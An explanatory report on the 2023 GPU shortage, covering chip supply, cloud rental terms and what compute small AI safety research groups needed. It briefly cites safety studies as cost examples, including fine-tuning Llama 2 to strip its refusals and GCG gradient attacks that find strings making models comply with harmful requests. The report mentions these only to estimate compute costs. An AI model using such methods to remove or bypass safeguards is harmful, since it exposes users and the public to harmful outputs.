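# The 2023 GPU shortage and its effect on academic and nonprofit AI safety research

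## Who needed GPUs in 2023, and how they were rented

During the 2023 GPU shortage, which lasted roughly a year, buyers wanted more of Nvidia's best artificial intelligence chips than Nvidia could supply. These were the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, and its faster 2022 successor, the H100. The shortage followed OpenAI's release of its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022 and eased in early 2024. Most users rent such chips over the internet from cloud companies, which had to choose whom to serve during the shortage.

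AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, runs partly on the same chips. Some of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, and the rest happens in small safety groups (university labs, nonprofits and independent teams). Most of the testimony about the shortage comes from startups, which wanted far more chips than a university lab usually does, and funders had paid for some safety clusters before the shortage began. Two common claims therefore need checking, that the shortage shut small safety groups out of rented computing power and that it pushed their funders into buying or pooling hardware instead.

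### Chips, nodes and clusters

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. A language model is stored as a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and running the model means doing arithmetic with those numbers for every word it produces. A GPU does this far faster than an ordinary processor (a CPU) if the weights fit in the GPU's memory.

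Large language models often don't fit on one GPU. At the usual 16-bit precision, a model needs about 2 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters, according to *Optimizing your LLM in production*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Llama 2 70B, the largest model in the family that Meta released for download in July 2023, therefore needs about 140 gigabytes. The A100 with the most memory has 80, so the model has to be split across at least two GPUs, and the speed of the connection between them matters. One common method gives each GPU a slice of every layer of the model, and the GPUs then have to exchange partial results at each layer, as Hugging Face's *Tensor parallelism* explains. The model has dozens of layers and the exchanges repeat for every word, so on a slow connection the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data.

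Manufacturers deal with this by putting several GPUs, usually eight, in one server, which engineers call a node. Nvidia's own H100 server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in total. In an eight-H100 server, any GPU can exchange data with any other at 900 gigabytes a second, which by Nvidia's figures is more than 14 times the speed of a standard connection inside a computer. A cluster is a set of nodes joined by a fast network. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a design in which each network connection carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. This is slower than the links inside a node, but the network equipment is still specialised and costly.

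Customers training models across several nodes needed a fast network between their GPUs, so free GPUs scattered across different buildings were no use to them. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Clay Pascal, August 2023), a widely read survey of the market, quotes an executive at a GPU cloud whose multi-node customers all asked for A100s or H100s with InfiniBand, the fast networking that Nvidia sells.

Very large models need a cluster merely to run. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which takes about a terabyte of GPU memory and so needs more than one node. Researchers can reduce the memory a model needs by storing its weights at lower precision. When Hugging Face did this with a model of about 15 billion parameters, memory use fell from 29 gigabytes to 15 at 8 bits and to under 10 at 4 bits, small enough for a gaming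 card. The model runs somewhat slower, however, and at 4 bits it sometimes gives different answers. That is fine for many purposes but awkward for researchers who want to study the exact numbers inside the model.

GPU use is measured in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours each one runs. Two GPUs running for 150 hours and 100 GPUs running for three hours both use 300 GPU-hours, and they cost the same at a flat hourly rate. But a project needs at least enough GPUs to meet its memory requirements, so its total GPU-hours don't show what kind of machine it needed.

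### Four ways to get computing power

Pascal describes four arrangements, ranging from pure renting to full ownership. They differ most in who loses money when a machine is idle.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machine | What the user commits to | Who pays for idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Cloud company | Nothing beyond the hours used | Cloud company |
| Reserved capacity | Cloud company | A set number of GPUs for a set period | User, until the contract ends |
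| Own servers in someone else's data centre (colocation) | User | The purchase price and a hosting fee | User |
| Own servers on site | User | The purchase price, plus space, power, cooling and staff | User |

Two kinds of companies rent out GPU capacity. The large clouds are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs.

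On-demand rental suits small research groups well because they use GPUs in bursts. A team might run experiments for two weeks and then spend two months writing. But on-demand rental only works when the cloud company has a machine free, and a company with a queue of customers willing to reserve machines has little reason to keep any spare for on-demand users.

Reserving one node for a year provides about 70,000 GPU-hours, which can be far more than a project needs. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), a project on detecting when a model is making things up, estimated its total use at about 300 GPU-hours. A lab that reserved a node only for that project would use less than 0.5% of the hours it paid for. An anonymous buyer told Pascal that Oracle had quoted nearly $4 an hour for an A100, almost twice Google's quote for the same commitment. At Google's implied price of about $2 an hour, the year's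 reservation would cost about $140,000, while the 300 hours the project needed would cost about $600.

Users who own their hardware take on all the risk. Pascal puts the price of an eight-H100 server at $300,000 to $460,000, depending on the maker and the support contract, with power and hosting making up perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the total cost of running a cluster. Colocation spares the owner from running a building, but the customer still owns the hardware, as Nvidia's description of its clusters shows. Owners can sell their GPUs, and by early 2024 some companies were doing so, partly because unused H100s were expensive to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*.

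Research groups can manage this risk by sharing a cluster, since one group may have a deadline in a month when another needs few GPUs. This applies whether the hardware is rented or owned.

### Which safety research needs a GPU

Researchers can do a good deal of safety research without buying or renting GPUs. Companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface). The researcher's program sends text to the company's computers, which run the model on the company's GPUs and send text back. The company charges by the amount of text, measured in word fragments called tokens.

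An API usually doesn't give access to the inside of a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts methods of testing a model by the access each requires. Researchers need only queries to run a set of test questions, write attacks by hand or search for harmful answers by trial and error. Other methods require the model's weights, or a way to work on them indirectly. In 2023, researchers who wanted to use those methods mostly had to download an open model and find a GPU to run it on.

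Researchers read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer, to learn what it represents internally, such as whether a statement is false. *Semantic Entropy Probes* needed two A100s to do this with 70-billion-parameter Llama models, consistent with the memory rule, and only a slice of one A100 for smaller models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used a machine with two H100s for the same step and rented GPUs from Lambda, Vast.ai and Runpod. The whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $7,000.

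**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model a little further on new examples, either to make it safer or to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model in about two hours on one H100. In work supported by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Gade and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 until it refused less than 1 percent of harmful instructions.

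Some attacks on language models are computed from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change the model's output. An attacker can use gradients to find, more or less mechanically, a string of characters that makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The best-known method is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposed a defence against such attacks, ran its experiments on a cluster of eight A100s and 16 smaller A6000s. GCG took about two hours per prompt there, so a hundred prompts, one after another, would take more than a week. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which included GCG attacks on models of up to 8 billion parameters, needed only one GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory for each run.

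**Training small models** took far more GPU time. *Pythia* (2023) trained a family of models from scratch so that researchers could study how models change during training and with size. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, took 510 GPU-hours on 32 A100s, or about 16 hours of running time. The largest, with 12 billion, took nearly 12 days on 256 A100s, which is as many GPUs as CAIS, a nonprofit, has in the entire cluster it shares among outside safety researchers. Including duplicate and repeat runs, the paper used 544,280 GPU-hours, around 1,800 times the total for *Semantic Entropy Probes*.

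Researchers who study models through an API need no GPUs of their own. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), a study of how models revise their decisions, used machines with ordinary processors to send company models the 38,460 queries in its main test. It also ran two open models on a single GPU, for about a day each.

Many projects use both GPUs and company models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a study of activations, relied on computing power that CoreWeave gave to the research group EleutherAI, and on free credits for OpenAI's models, which were used to describe the findings. Studies of outward behaviour can also need a lot of GPU time. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tested how faithfully models explain their own answers, and it used about 80,000 GPU-hours because it covered so many open models. It also tested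 seven company models, for which the only charge was for tokens.

Researchers who used an API did not have to find their own GPUs, but the shortage still affected them because API providers needed GPUs too. Pascal cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a lack of GPUs was delaying the company's plans to offer fine-tuning and dedicated capacity.

Unless it involves training a model from scratch, the typical safety experiment fits on one or two GPUs, or at most a single node. Pascal estimated that startups were ordering dozens or low hundreds of H100s for fine-tuning and thousands for training. The comparison is limited because several of the safety experiments cited here date from after the shortage, and because published papers leave out experiments that were dropped for lack of GPUs.

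### Price, availability and contract

"We couldn't get GPUs" can describe at least three different situations.

A lab may find a machine available to rent by the hour but be unable to afford enough hours. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) is a clear example. One pass of fine-tuning on one dataset took over 100 A100 GPU-hours, each safety test cost more than $5 in OpenAI fees, and the paper cites these costs as the reason it didn't include more repeat runs. University labs were also short of money before ChatGPT, so a complaint about cost from 2023 is evidence about the shortage only if prices had risen.

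A lab might also have the money and accept the terms, but find that the cloud has no machines free to rent. Pascal's contacts in the industry told him in August 2023 that Azure and Google Cloud were effectively out of capacity, and that AWS was close to it. But they were talking about companies that wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s. A student who wanted two A100s for a weekend might still have found them.

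Contract terms are the remaining obstacle, and the easiest to mistake for one of the others. Even when GPUs are available at a tolerable hourly price, a seller may only rent them in quantities or for periods that a small group can't use. Pascal describes new startups signing three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. A lab with a $50,000 grant couldn't afford a contract of that size, whatever the hourly rate.

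These problems need different remedies. A grant for cloud rental solves a price problem but doesn't help when providers have no GPUs available. Pooling helps most with contracts, because ten labs together can sign one that a single lab can't. Buying hardware gives a group machines that nobody else can take, but buyers in 2023 also had to wait for delivery.

Running large models is also difficult for reasons that have little to do with the shortage. CAIS describes it as "expensive and often cumbersome", and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name both engineering and funding as barriers. Splitting a model over many GPUs takes skill that a small group may not have, even when GPUs are plentiful.

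### From November 2022 to early 2024

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By the spring of 2023, customers of the four large clouds were reporting waits of months to rent GPUs, according to eMarketer's *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace*. Between March and May, the cloud companies announced their first, limited offers of H100s. In August, Pascal expected large orders to stay difficult until at least the end of the year. By the end of February 2024, waiting times for H100s had fallen from a peak of 8 to 11 months to 3 or 4 months, and AWS had begun renting GPUs for shorter periods (TrendForce, 2024). Later in 2024 the wait fell again, to between 8 and 12 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*.

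## Supply figures: why there were too few chips and how Nvidia shared them out

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them under contract. In 2023, TSMC couldn't finish as many as Nvidia's customers wanted. The delay came late in the process, after TSMC had made the processors.

### From wafer to server

TSMC makes the H100's processor by printing many copies on a wafer, a disc of silicon, and cutting them apart. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data much faster than ordinary memory. Pascal's *Nvidia H100 GPUs* names SK Hynix as the main supplier. TSMC joins processor and memory in one package with a technique it calls CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). According to HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up*, big data-centre GPUs could hardly reach the memory speeds they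 need without packaging like this. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build the packaged GPUs into servers.

Packaging was the bottleneck. In TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on 20 July, chief executive C. C. Wei told analysts that the company had no trouble making the processors but that its CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight. TSMC planned to double that capacity in 2024, and Wei expected the tightness to ease towards the end of that year. Other details from the call support his statement that making the processors was not a problem. TSMC was using less of its factory capacity than before, AI processors brought in only about 6 percent of its revenue, and it expected total revenue to fall by about 10 percent in 2023 because demand for other chips was weak.

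In September 2023 Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman, said that the company could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs and would take a year and a half to catch up, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Prediction* (2023). TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reports that he blamed a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS. Waits for H100s had fallen sharply by February 2024, much sooner than Liu's forecast suggested.

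The evidence that memory was also a bottleneck is weaker than the evidence about TSMC, whose executives admitted on the record to a problem in their own factories. An unnamed researcher told Pascal that HBM was in short supply because it is so hard to make. Pascal had the impression that Nvidia wanted more of it from SK Hynix, and that Samsung and Micron had not yet raised their output.

Charlie Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX server business, rejected the word "shortage". He told VentureBeat in August 2023 that Nvidia was building plenty of GPUs, that cloud companies had already sold much of their capacity, and that the missing part was usually some small component on the board. This is hard to reconcile with TSMC's account, unless he counted packaging as a component. He had a point about cloud companies, though, because a lab can't rent a GPU that its cloud provider has promised to someone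 else.

Supply was also slow to respond. Pascal estimated that an H100 took about six months from the start of production to being ready for sale, but he based this on one conversation and wanted someone to confirm it. If he is right, a chip that TSMC started the day after ChatGPT's release would have been ready around the end of May 2023. That timing fits Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which rose from $4.28 billion in February to April to $10.32 billion in May to July, according to Nvidia (2023). Adding packaging capacity took longer still. By August Nvidia had qualified additional CoWoS suppliers, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, expected supply to grow every quarter through the following year, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*.

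### The estimate of 432,000 H100s

The best-known estimate of demand is Pascal's, from August 2023. He listed the large buyers he knew of, guessed how many H100s each might want, and added them up to about 432,000, worth about $15 billion at roughly $35,000 each.

| Buyer | H100s wanted, by Pascal's guess |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or "100k or more" |
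| Azure, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle | 30,000 each |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other GPU clouds | 100,000 together |
| Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character | 10,000 each |

The list adds up to 432,000 only if Meta's figure is 100,000. If Meta's figure is 25,000, the total is 357,000, so about a sixth of the headline figure depends on one thing someone told Pascal about Meta.

Pascal called the numbers "total ballparks and guessing" and warned that they count some GPUs twice, once for the cloud provider that buys them and again for the customer that rents them. OpenAI rented from Azure, for example, and Anthropic from AWS and Google Cloud. The AI startups on the list account for 112,000 GPUs, so double counting could have added at most that many. But Pascal also left out banks, trading firms and Chinese companies. Four Chinese companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according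 to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, a 2023 news summary from DeepLearning.AI.

Pascal also treated the total as a rough measure of excess demand. That can't be quite right, because Inflection's 22,000 GPUs included several thousand that the company was already running, and Pascal expected many of the other buyers to upgrade over time instead of ordering at once.

Fifteen billion dollars was about three and a half times Nvidia's data-centre revenue for February to April, but only one and a half times the figure for May to July. Pascal wrote before Nvidia published the May to July figure, which he had guessed would be $8 billion. The comparison is rough because data-centre revenue also includes A100s, networking equipment and chips for China.

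Later estimates of shipments make a better comparison. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates how many chips Nvidia delivered in each quarter. Epoch AI starts from the revenue Nvidia reports, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides by an estimated price, which for an H100 in 2023 was $27,000 to $35,000. As a check, its model gives 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation by October 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had put the number at 4 million. These are Epoch AI's figures for 2023, rounded and without the versions made for China:

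| Quarter | H100s delivered (90% range) | A100s delivered |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 57,000 (48,000 to 67,000) | 59,000 |
| April to June | 151,000 (128,000 to 179,000) | 64,000 |
| July to September | 260,000 (219,000 to 307,000) | 55,000 |
| October to December | 422,000 (356,000 to 501,000) | 15,000 |

By these figures, Nvidia delivered about 680,000 H100s in the second half of 2023, more than one and a half times Pascal's estimate of total demand, yet buyers were still waiting months for more at the end of the year. The estimate was therefore probably lower than the number of chips needed to end the shortage, even though it counted some demand twice.

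Other analysts' counts differ widely. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped over 300,000 H100s in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter*. That is twice Epoch AI's figure and well outside its range. TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs for the whole year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024), but that category is much broader than H100s and A100s.

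These figures reveal little about small safety groups. Pascal's list includes no universities or nonprofits, and he had no reason to include them. If a thousand small groups had each wanted a node of eight H100s, they would have needed 8,000 GPUs, less than 2 percent of his total. The clouds could have served all of them or none without visibly changing these figures. Delivery counts also leave out experiments that labs dropped, or ran on smaller models, because they couldn't find a machine.

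The A100 column is more relevant to small groups, since several of the safety projects described earlier ran on one or two A100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia delivered about 190,000 A100s in 2023, down from roughly 700,000 in 2022. Nearly all the growth in supply was in H100s. Small groups could still benefit if companies moved to H100s and gave up their A100s, which one GPU cloud executive told Pascal he expected to happen over the next few years.

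### Who got the chips

Nvidia didn't have enough GPUs to meet demand, so it had to decide how many each customer would get. Huang told investors in February 2024, "We allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). He added that it made no sense to allocate chips to a data centre that wasn't ready for them (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*).

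Huang gave more detail in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when GPUs were short again. He said that customers send Nvidia forecasts and then place purchase orders, and that Nvidia fills the orders in the sequence they arrive, though it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. He denied that Nvidia steered chips to particular GPU clouds to keep them in business.

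Pascal had heard something different in 2023, mostly from GPU cloud executives who didn't want to be named. He reported that Nvidia considered who would use the chips and preferred famous brands and startups with strong pedigrees. A cloud that asked for 10,000 H100s for Inflection might get them on top of its usual allocation, whereas a request for 10,000 for general use would count against it. Buyers also did better if they placed larger orders, paid more up front and looked low-risk.

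Pascal's contacts also believed that Nvidia supplied fewer chips to cloud companies that were building rival chips, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all were. He marked part of this as speculation. VentureBeat stated as fact, without giving a source, that CoreWeave was well supplied because it was not building rival chips.

CoreWeave does fit the theory. It made no chips, Nvidia had invested in it, and it was the first cloud to offer H100s. Pascal estimated CoreWeave's bookings at 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, compared with about 25,000 at Google Cloud, a far bigger company. But CoreWeave would also have done well under Huang's rules if it ordered early and had its buildings ready.

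The largest companies' purchases are harder to explain by Nvidia penalising competitors. Omdia estimated that Microsoft and Meta had bought as many as 150,000 H100s each, and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent 50,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. These estimates add up to 500,000, about as many GPUs as Omdia thought Nvidia had sold to all customers that quarter, so they probably cover a longer period. Microsoft and Meta bought the most even though both were developing their own chips. However, Oracle got as many as Amazon despite having a much smaller cloud business. If Nvidia did penalise competitors, the penalty was small enough for a very large order to outweigh it.

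There is better evidence that large buyers had an advantage. Large cloud providers accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2024, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. Small safety groups mostly rented chips, so their access depended on how many their cloud provider had obtained from Nvidia and which customers the provider chose to serve. A modest overall shortfall can be severe for small customers. If supply covers 80 percent of orders and every seller fills its largest orders first, the smallest customers bear the entire 20 percent shortfall.

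### Prices and hoarding

A seller with too many customers can raise prices until some of them drop out. Pascal thought Nvidia was doing this to some extent, but clearly not enough to eliminate the queue. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* gives a retail price of around $33,000 for an H100 and second-hand prices on eBay of $40,000 to $51,000, so some buyers would have paid well above retail. Epoch AI collected a small set of public price listings for H100 servers and found no clear trend over time.

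Huang told Patel that raising prices when demand jumps is bad business, because customers need to be able to rely on a quote. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound for a company that hopes to sell to the same few buyers for decades. Robison adds that customers who distrusted Nvidia might turn to its competitor AMD, or order more than they needed. Higher prices might not have helped a university lab anyway, since they would have shortened the queue partly by driving out buyers with small budgets.

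Even the largest buyers were worried about getting enough GPUs. In its 2023 annual report, Microsoft added GPUs to its warning that it might suffer outages if it couldn't get the infrastructure it needed, VentureBeat reported. Companies use that part of the report to list things that could go wrong, so the warning isn't evidence that any outage occurred.

Worry about supply can make a shortage worse. A company that expects to wait most of a year for GPUs has good reason to order next year's chips now, and one that expects to receive only part of its order has reason to ask for more than it wants. Both lengthen the queue, which gives other companies reason to do the same. An executive at a GPU cloud told Pascal that this cycle could happen, and Pascal wrote that some companies were already ordering chips they didn't yet need.

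Padded orders also make it risky to build new capacity. In July 2023 a Morgan Stanley analyst asked TSMC how it could tell whether demand was real when customers were booking so aggressively. Liu replied that nobody could extrapolate from a "short-term frenzy", and that TSMC couldn't predict whether the surge would last into the next year. Wei said the company was expanding CoWoS as fast as it could, but those doubts gave it reason to be careful about how much capacity it added.

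It is unknown how much of the demand was hoarding, and a huge order doesn't prove it. Inflection, a startup founded to build chatbots, announced in June 2023 that it had acquired 22,000 H100s, about 86 times as many GPUs as CAIS has in its cluster for safety researchers. According to Deccan Herald, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, planned to spend at least 95 percent of its $1.3 billion in funding on GPUs. Other startups asked him to share, and he said the company was already at full capacity. He told Pascal in August that well over 3,500 of the GPUs were running and that all 22,000 would be by December. Better evidence that some buyers had ordered too many came in early 2024, when companies began reselling unused H100s, but the shortage was already easing by then.

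## Contract terms and availability checks: how clouds chose whom to serve

GPU rental prices rose, but demand still exceeded supply, so cloud companies also rationed GPUs through waitlists, minimum commitments and priority for favoured customers.

Much of the evidence from the spring of 2023 comes from an April article in The Information, a technology news site, which reported that AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were limiting customers' access to GPU servers. IT Brew (2023), Slashdot's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*, eMarketer and DeepLearning.AI's *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* all summarised that article, so they rely on the same investigation. The investigation was fairly solid, since the reporters interviewed both the cloud companies and their customers.

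### Waitlists

George Sivulka runs Hebbia, a startup that makes AI productivity software. Before the shortage, he asked his cloud provider for more GPU servers whenever Hebbia grew. By August 2023, his contacts at the cloud companies either didn't answer or put him on a four-month waitlist, according to Deccan Herald. Erin Price Wright of Index Ventures, a venture capital firm, said in the same article that the startups it had invested in faced waitlists of up to nine months. The longest waits the article mentions were almost a year.

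These figures come from people with a bad experience to report and are not averages. Shih (2023) put the delays at "weeks and even months" in an analyst's note from that July, *AI demand, GPU shortages straining hyperscalers; challenges and market implications*.

How long a customer waited also depended on how many GPUs it wanted. Chetan Kapoor, a director of product management at AWS, said that a customer who asked for 1,000 GPUs "tomorrow" would have to wait for AWS to fit it in, but that AWS could work something out with a flexible customer. He told WIRED for its August 2023 story *Nvidia Chip Shortages Leave AI Startups Scrambling for Computing Power* that his typical generative AI customer was using hundreds of GPUs. In April, one of The Information's sources had complained that a startup could "maybe" get one server, as Slashdot quotes the article, though one server is enough for most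 safety experiments.

Customers were also waiting for different chips at different times. AWS (2023) didn't make its H100 servers generally available until 26 July 2023, so customers who couldn't rent GPUs from AWS in April must mostly have been asking for A100s and older chips, the chips small safety groups tended to use.

A cloud company can run a waitlist very cheaply and use it to judge how many GPUs to order. This was valuable in 2023 because orders took months to fill. In April Nvidia was two to three months behind on new orders for cloud servers, according to eMarketer. In August *Nvidia H100 GPUs* estimated that a startup ordering 5,000 GPUs might get 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six.

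A seller with a waitlist can also serve people out of order. Sivulka got his customers and other connections to make his case to the cloud companies, which would have been pointless if the companies had served everyone strictly in turn.

### Minimum commitments

Pascal's three-year contracts, worth $10 million to $50 million for up to a few thousand GPUs, were typical of new startups building models from scratch. The $10 million figure was not the minimum a seller would accept.

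The upper end of Pascal's range isn't quite consistent either. Three years is 26,280 hours, so at $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million pays for about 190 GPUs and $50 million for about 950. A startup that got 2,000 GPUs for $50 million would have paid 95 cents per GPU-hour, far below any H100 price that sellers were advertising in 2023. Either the largest contracts cost more than $50 million or they covered older chips.

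Evan Conrad's experience comes closer to showing a real minimum contract length. He co-founded San Francisco Compute (SF Compute), which rents out GPUs for short periods, after failing to get a short contract himself. In Latent Space's *SF Compute*, a 2025 podcast interview, he said that he had wanted thousands of A100s for about a month to train a music model, but every seller told him to sign for at least a year. He had expected to get a month because buying small amounts on demand or by the month had worked. Although Conrad had good reason to complain, his account supports a year-long minimum only for large clusters.

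According to Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024), many H100 providers pushed hard in 2023 for commitments of three to five years at $4 or more per GPU-hour, typically with 50 to 100 percent paid up front. On those terms, 64 H100s for three years would have cost at least $6.7 million, with at least $3.4 million due at the start.

FluidStack, a small provider, accepted reservations of a week or a month. Zohaib Ahmed, who runs the speech-generation startup Resemble AI, turned to it after finding that CoreWeave and Lambda were encouraging longer commitments. He also said that a Lambda sales representative wrote to him every Monday asking if he wanted to reserve H100s. At least one GPU cloud therefore had H100s in August 2023 for customers who would reserve them.

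Long contracts suited sellers because GPUs are expensive and lose value quickly. Cheah puts the cost of buying and installing one H100 at $50,000 or more. At the early rental price he gives, $4.70 an hour, a seller would earn back $50,000 in a little over 14 months if it rented the GPU out every hour. A seller renting by the week risked prices falling before then. By Cheah's figures, the price rose above $8 at its peak, fell to about $2.85 at the start of 2024, and was between $1 and $2 for short rentals by August 2024. He calculates that a new H100 loses money over five years if it rents for less than $1.65 an hour.

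A three-year contract passes that risk to the customer. It also lets the seller borrow at a lower interest rate when a reliable customer has promised to pay. If the customer pays up front, the seller needs to borrow less. SF Compute's sales page, *A supercomputer built for startups*, gives the same reasons for its competitors' behaviour.

To get his month, Conrad signed a one-year contract and tried to rent out the other 11 months. The company owed about $500,000 every 30 days and had about $500,000 in the bank, so a single unsold month would have bankrupted it. He told the interviewer that he now understood why everyone had turned him down.

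Long reservations left fewer GPUs for everybody else, because some customers reserved GPUs and then left them idle. The Information reported in April 2023 that Microsoft was offering refunds to Azure customers who weren't using the GPUs they had reserved. Microsoft declined to comment when WIRED asked about it. If the report is right, some Azure customers were paying for GPUs they didn't use while others were waiting for them.

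### Who went first

Yasyf Mohamedali, an engineer at the venture capital firm Root Ventures, said in April 2023 it was impossible to find servers without paying in advance or already knowing someone at the provider. Naveen Rao, who ran the startup MosaicML, said customers who had committed to several years of spending had better luck getting large blocks of servers. Both remarks come from *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*.

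Sharon Zhou, co-founder of the startup Lamini, said that getting GPUs was "about who you know", according to *The AI Boom Runs on Chips but Their Supply Trails Demand*. Astria, an image-generation startup in Tel Aviv, got extra capacity at AWS with help from Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, which was a close partner of AWS. Most academics don't have a contact like that, though most also need fewer GPUs than Astria.

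Azure is the clearest case of a cloud putting one customer ahead of the rest. Pascal wrote that most of its H100s were going to OpenAI, and an anonymous contact told him that Microsoft's own employees had to queue for GPUs the way people queued for university mainframes in the 1970s.

A customer's past spending could matter too. Cloud companies set quotas, which limit how many machines of each type an account can run. A reader commenting on a July 2023 article in The Next Platform, a trade publication, complained that AWS wouldn't grant a quota for even one H100 server until a customer had spent "real money" on lesser machines. The only source for this is that anonymous comment, but if it's accurate, a lab with a new account and a grant to spend could have been unable to rent an H100 server even when one was available.

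These practices make sense for the seller. Upfront payment funds the next batch of GPUs and removes the risk that the customer won't pay. A multi-year commitment helps the cloud plan how much to build. A recommendation from someone the sales staff trust is an easy way to judge an unknown startup. And if Pascal's contacts were right that Nvidia gave clouds extra chips for customers it was excited about, clouds had another reason to favour well-known customers.

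A university lab has little to offer on any of these counts. It is unlikely to go bankrupt, but that matters little to a seller on a $5,000 order. Conrad called graduate students the "worst possible customer" for an ordinary GPU cloud, because they graduate and their projects stop spending. He said it with affection, since his business is selling to customers whom other clouds neglect, including students.

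### What a six-hour job would have cost

Eric Jonas, a former University of Chicago computer scientist, had a new company that needed 64 GPUs for six hours at a time. If a group used 64 H100s for six hours once a week, each run would take 64 × 6 = 384 GPU-hours, and a year of runs would take 19,968.

At $2 per GPU-hour, a six-hour run on 64 GPUs costs $768, and a year of weekly runs costs $39,936. If the seller requires a year's reservation, the group has to pay for 64 × 8,760 = 560,640 GPU-hours, which costs $1,121,280 at the same rate. The group would use about 3.6 percent of the hours it paid for.

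The $2 rate is a generous assumption. It comes from *Show HN* (flaque, 2023), a July post on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which SF Compute's founders offered H100s for just under $2 an hour, less than half of what Cheah says most sellers were charging.

AWS charged much more, listing a server with eight H100s at $98.32 an hour, or $12.29 per GPU-hour, according to Data Center Dynamics. (The same server listed at $55.04 in April 2026, according to Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price*.) At the 2023 price, one run on eight servers would cost $4,719, a year of runs $245,407, and keeping the servers all year about $6.9 million. But AWS gave large discounts to customers who committed to longer terms. The Next Platform calculated that one server cost $2.58 million for three years on demand and $1.13 million reserved. Eight reserved servers would cost about $9 million over three years.

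The group could also buy eight servers. At Pascal's prices of $300,000 to $380,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million to $3.04 million, before electricity, hosting and staff. The table spreads this cost over five years, the lifespan Cheah assumes.

| How the group gets 64 H100s | Cost per year | Cost per GPU-hour it uses |
|---|---|---|
| On demand at $2 | $39,936 | $2 |
| On demand at AWS's list price | $245,407 | $12.29 |
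| Bought outright | $480,000 to $608,000 | $24 to $30 |
| Reserved for a year at $2 | $1,121,280 | $56 |
| Reserved from AWS for three years | about $3 million | about $151 |

For a group that works in short bursts, the contract matters much more than the hourly price. The AWS list price is about six times the $2 rate, but having to reserve the GPUs for the whole year multiplies the cost by 28. A $50,000 grant would pay for a full year of runs at $2 on demand, ten runs at AWS's list price, or 16 days of the $2 reservation.

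Buying looks better than reserving in this example because an owner keeps the machines for five years and pays roughly one dollar per GPU-hour, used or not, before running costs. But the group would have to do its weekly runs for about ten years before AWS's on-demand charges matched the price of the servers. It would also have to find the money up front and then wait for delivery. Pascal described lead times for eight-GPU servers as "terrible".

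This changes if the group uses its GPUs more. AWS's three-year reservation cost about 44 percent of the on-demand price, so it was cheaper for anyone who would use the machines more than about 74 hours a week. A single lab would struggle to keep 64 GPUs that busy, but ten labs sharing them might manage it.

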